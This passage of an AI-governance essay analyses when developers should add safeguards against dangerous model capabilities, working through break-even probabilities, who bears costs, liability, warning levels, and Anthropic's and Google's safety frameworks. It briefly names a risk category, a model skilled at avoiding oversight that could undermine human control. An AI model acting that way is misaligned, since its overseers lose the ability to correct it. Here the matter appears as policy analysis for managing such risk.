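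Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion if the model had crossed the threshold. (The numbers here are invented, and putting a price on deaths is crude.) The safeguards are then worthwhile if the chance of a crossing is above 5%. In the earlier example, where one model in five had crossed before testing, a clear result from a test that misses half of the dangerous models left a 12% chance of a crossing, so the developer should use the safeguards. If the test missed only one dangerous model in ten, the chance would be 2.7%, and the developer should go without them. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that their model had passed a safety test, yet only the one with the more sensitive test should go without safeguards.

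The break-even probability is very sensitive to L. If the averted loss were $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.05%, and almost any advanced model would need the safeguards. People who want developers to rule capabilities out often have losses of this size in mind. Those who want positive evidence may think the losses are smaller, or that safeguards would avert little of them. If criminals can switch to an unrestricted model that is nearly as good, blocking them on one model might avert $100 million instead of $1 billion, which would raise the break-even probability to 50%.

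It also matters who bears each cost. Suppose the developer bears $40 million of the $50 million in lost sales and extra work, and legitimate users bear the other $10 million through blocked requests and delays. If there is a disaster, most of the loss falls on people other than the developer and those users.

| Who decides | Share of the safeguards' cost | Share of the loss averted | Break-even probability |
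| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone together | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| The developer | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |
| Legitimate users | $10 million | $20 million | 50% |
| The rest of the public | Nothing | $930 million | Any probability above zero |

At a 12% chance of crossing the threshold, a developer that considered only its own costs would omit the safeguards, even though they are clearly worthwhile overall. The public has the opposite bias and would demand safeguards for any model with the slightest chance of being dangerous. The biologist and the engineer who complain about false alarms are describing real problems, but they aren't well placed to judge the overall effect either.

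Liability can bring the developer's decision closer to the best decision overall. If the developer had to pay for half of the $1 billion loss, its break-even probability would fall from 80% to 8%, so it would add the safeguards at a probability of 12%. This works only if the developer could pay, which is doubtful for the largest catastrophes.

The same numbers show why a developer might test too little. Suppose a perfect test existed. At 12%, the best choice without the test is to pay $50 million for the safeguards. With it, the safeguards would be needed only 12% of the time, at an expected cost of $6 million, so the test would be worth up to $44 million to everyone together. Without the test, a developer bearing only $50 million of the loss would leave the safeguards out, at an expected cost to itself of $6 million. The test would lower that cost to $4.8 million, saving the developer only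 $1.2 million.

Real tests are far from perfect, and developers care about more than money, so the true gap is probably smaller. But the example suggests that requiring developers to produce evidence is not enough. Someone who bears more of the loss also has to set the standard for how hard developers try.

### Adding warning levels

A single threshold forces a choice between two findings even when the probability is somewhere in between. Safeguards have different break-even points. Suppose the break-even probability is 1% for monitoring, 5% for strict filters, and 50% for security strong enough to stop a state. At 12%, a developer should add the monitoring and the filters but not the strongest security. Intermediate warning levels would let it set this response by policy instead of deciding case by case.

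Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 prompted a further argument for such levels. A threshold like CB-2 is defined by an end result, which is that the model enables a team to design and deploy a new weapon. A developer can conclude that a model has not crossed it by identifying one step the model can't do, but showing that the model has crossed it requires evidence about the whole process, which the developer can't ethically test from start to finish. This favors findings of "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

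Suppose making a weapon takes eight steps and a model can help enough with all of them. For each step, reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it can't. If these errors are independent, there is a 57% chance that reviewers will make this mistake on at least one step and clear the model. Adding more steps makes the analysis look more thorough but increases the chance of wrongly clearing the model.

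If neither the model nor its users can complete a necessary step, they can't produce a weapon, however well the model does on the other steps. One missing step is then a sound reason for a negative finding, but the developer has to show that the users couldn't complete that step themselves. This is difficult for CB-2 because it concerns teams with expert backing, not novices.

The accompanying proposal keeps the final thresholds and adds warning levels tied to particular bottlenecks. A level might depend on how much time a model saves people in an uplift trial, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Developers would set these levels before testing and say which safeguards each one triggers. A model that removed one major bottleneck would trigger stronger safeguards even if other bottlenecks remained, and the developer would have to justify not acting.

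Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, already has something similar. Below its "critical" capability levels, it adds "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as triggering a proportionate response before a model reaches a critical level. The precautionary default is part of the definition of one tracked level, which applies when a model is so good at avoiding oversight that, without further measures, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

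Google's tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does much less to solve the problem. It still depends on a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm, which is an end result, so one missing step can again lead to a negative finding. Google has no tracked level for cybersecurity. Its separate alert thresholds are closer to the bottleneck proposal because they can draw on test scores and expert opinion. But if a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the threshold. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold score was badly chosen, but it could also let Google avoid acting on a sound one.

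Warning levels can't remove the uncertainty, because a weak scaffold can keep a model's score below a warning level as well as below the final threshold. More levels also mean more false alarms, which are a serious problem unless the first safeguards are easy to adopt. The case for warning levels is strongest where a developer can add mild measures early, such as extra monitoring, and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence.

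### Assessing overall risk instead

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same ambiguity. Its Risk Reports assess overall risk, so their main conclusion no longer depends on whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. In the calculation above, this means estimating the remaining danger instead of only determining whether the model has crossed the threshold. Such an estimate can account for strong safeguards and reveal a danger that no threshold covers.

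It may also make findings more honest. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. They were initially negative about the new policy but came to think it was better for the company to be open about what it would do than to make a commitment it wouldn't keep.

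Critics object that outsiders now have less to check. Under the new policy, developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks who decides whether an argument is strong. Presumably Anthropic does. He thinks a company can always convince itself if enough depends on it, and that even people who trust Anthropic may not want every other developer to judge its own case. Williams and Freund similarly write that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework." The policy requires outside review only if Anthropic has significantly redacted a report on a model past its very high threshold for automated research.

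The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request an outside review partly addresses this. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, the trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. This is an improvement because the company can't choose the reviewers alone, but the trust doesn't have to request a review.

The old thresholds were also harder to check than they looked. Stelling and colleagues found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, the one for a dramatic acceleration in AI research, had a quantitative definition, and the company didn't explain how it would measure that acceleration. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues more broadly that developers choose the risks, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards. This criticism applies whether a developer publishes a finding about a threshold or a report on overall risk.

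Still, thresholds let outsiders check whether a developer had followed through, because it had written down in advance what it would do if it found that a model had crossed one. The change also removed an intermediate step for AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The new threshold requires a doubling of the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz wants another threshold well before that point. A developer could restore much of what was lost by including warning levels and fixed responses in its risk reports.

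None of this solves the problem of competition, which Anthropic gives as its main reason for the new policy. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, safeguards cost each of them $50 million, and attackers will switch to any model that lacks them. If all five add safeguards, they spend $250 million to avert a possible loss of $5 billion, which is worthwhile if the chance of a crossing is above 5%. But a company that acts alone averts nothing, because attackers will use one of the other four models. Each company could reasonably conclude that its own safeguards weren't worth the money, however likely a crossing was.

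A government could require all five to act. It would then have to decide what counts as enough evidence, and Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse an arbitrary power to block releases. Fixed thresholds would limit officials' discretion better than a general judgment about risk would, though they would sometimes lead to the wrong decision.
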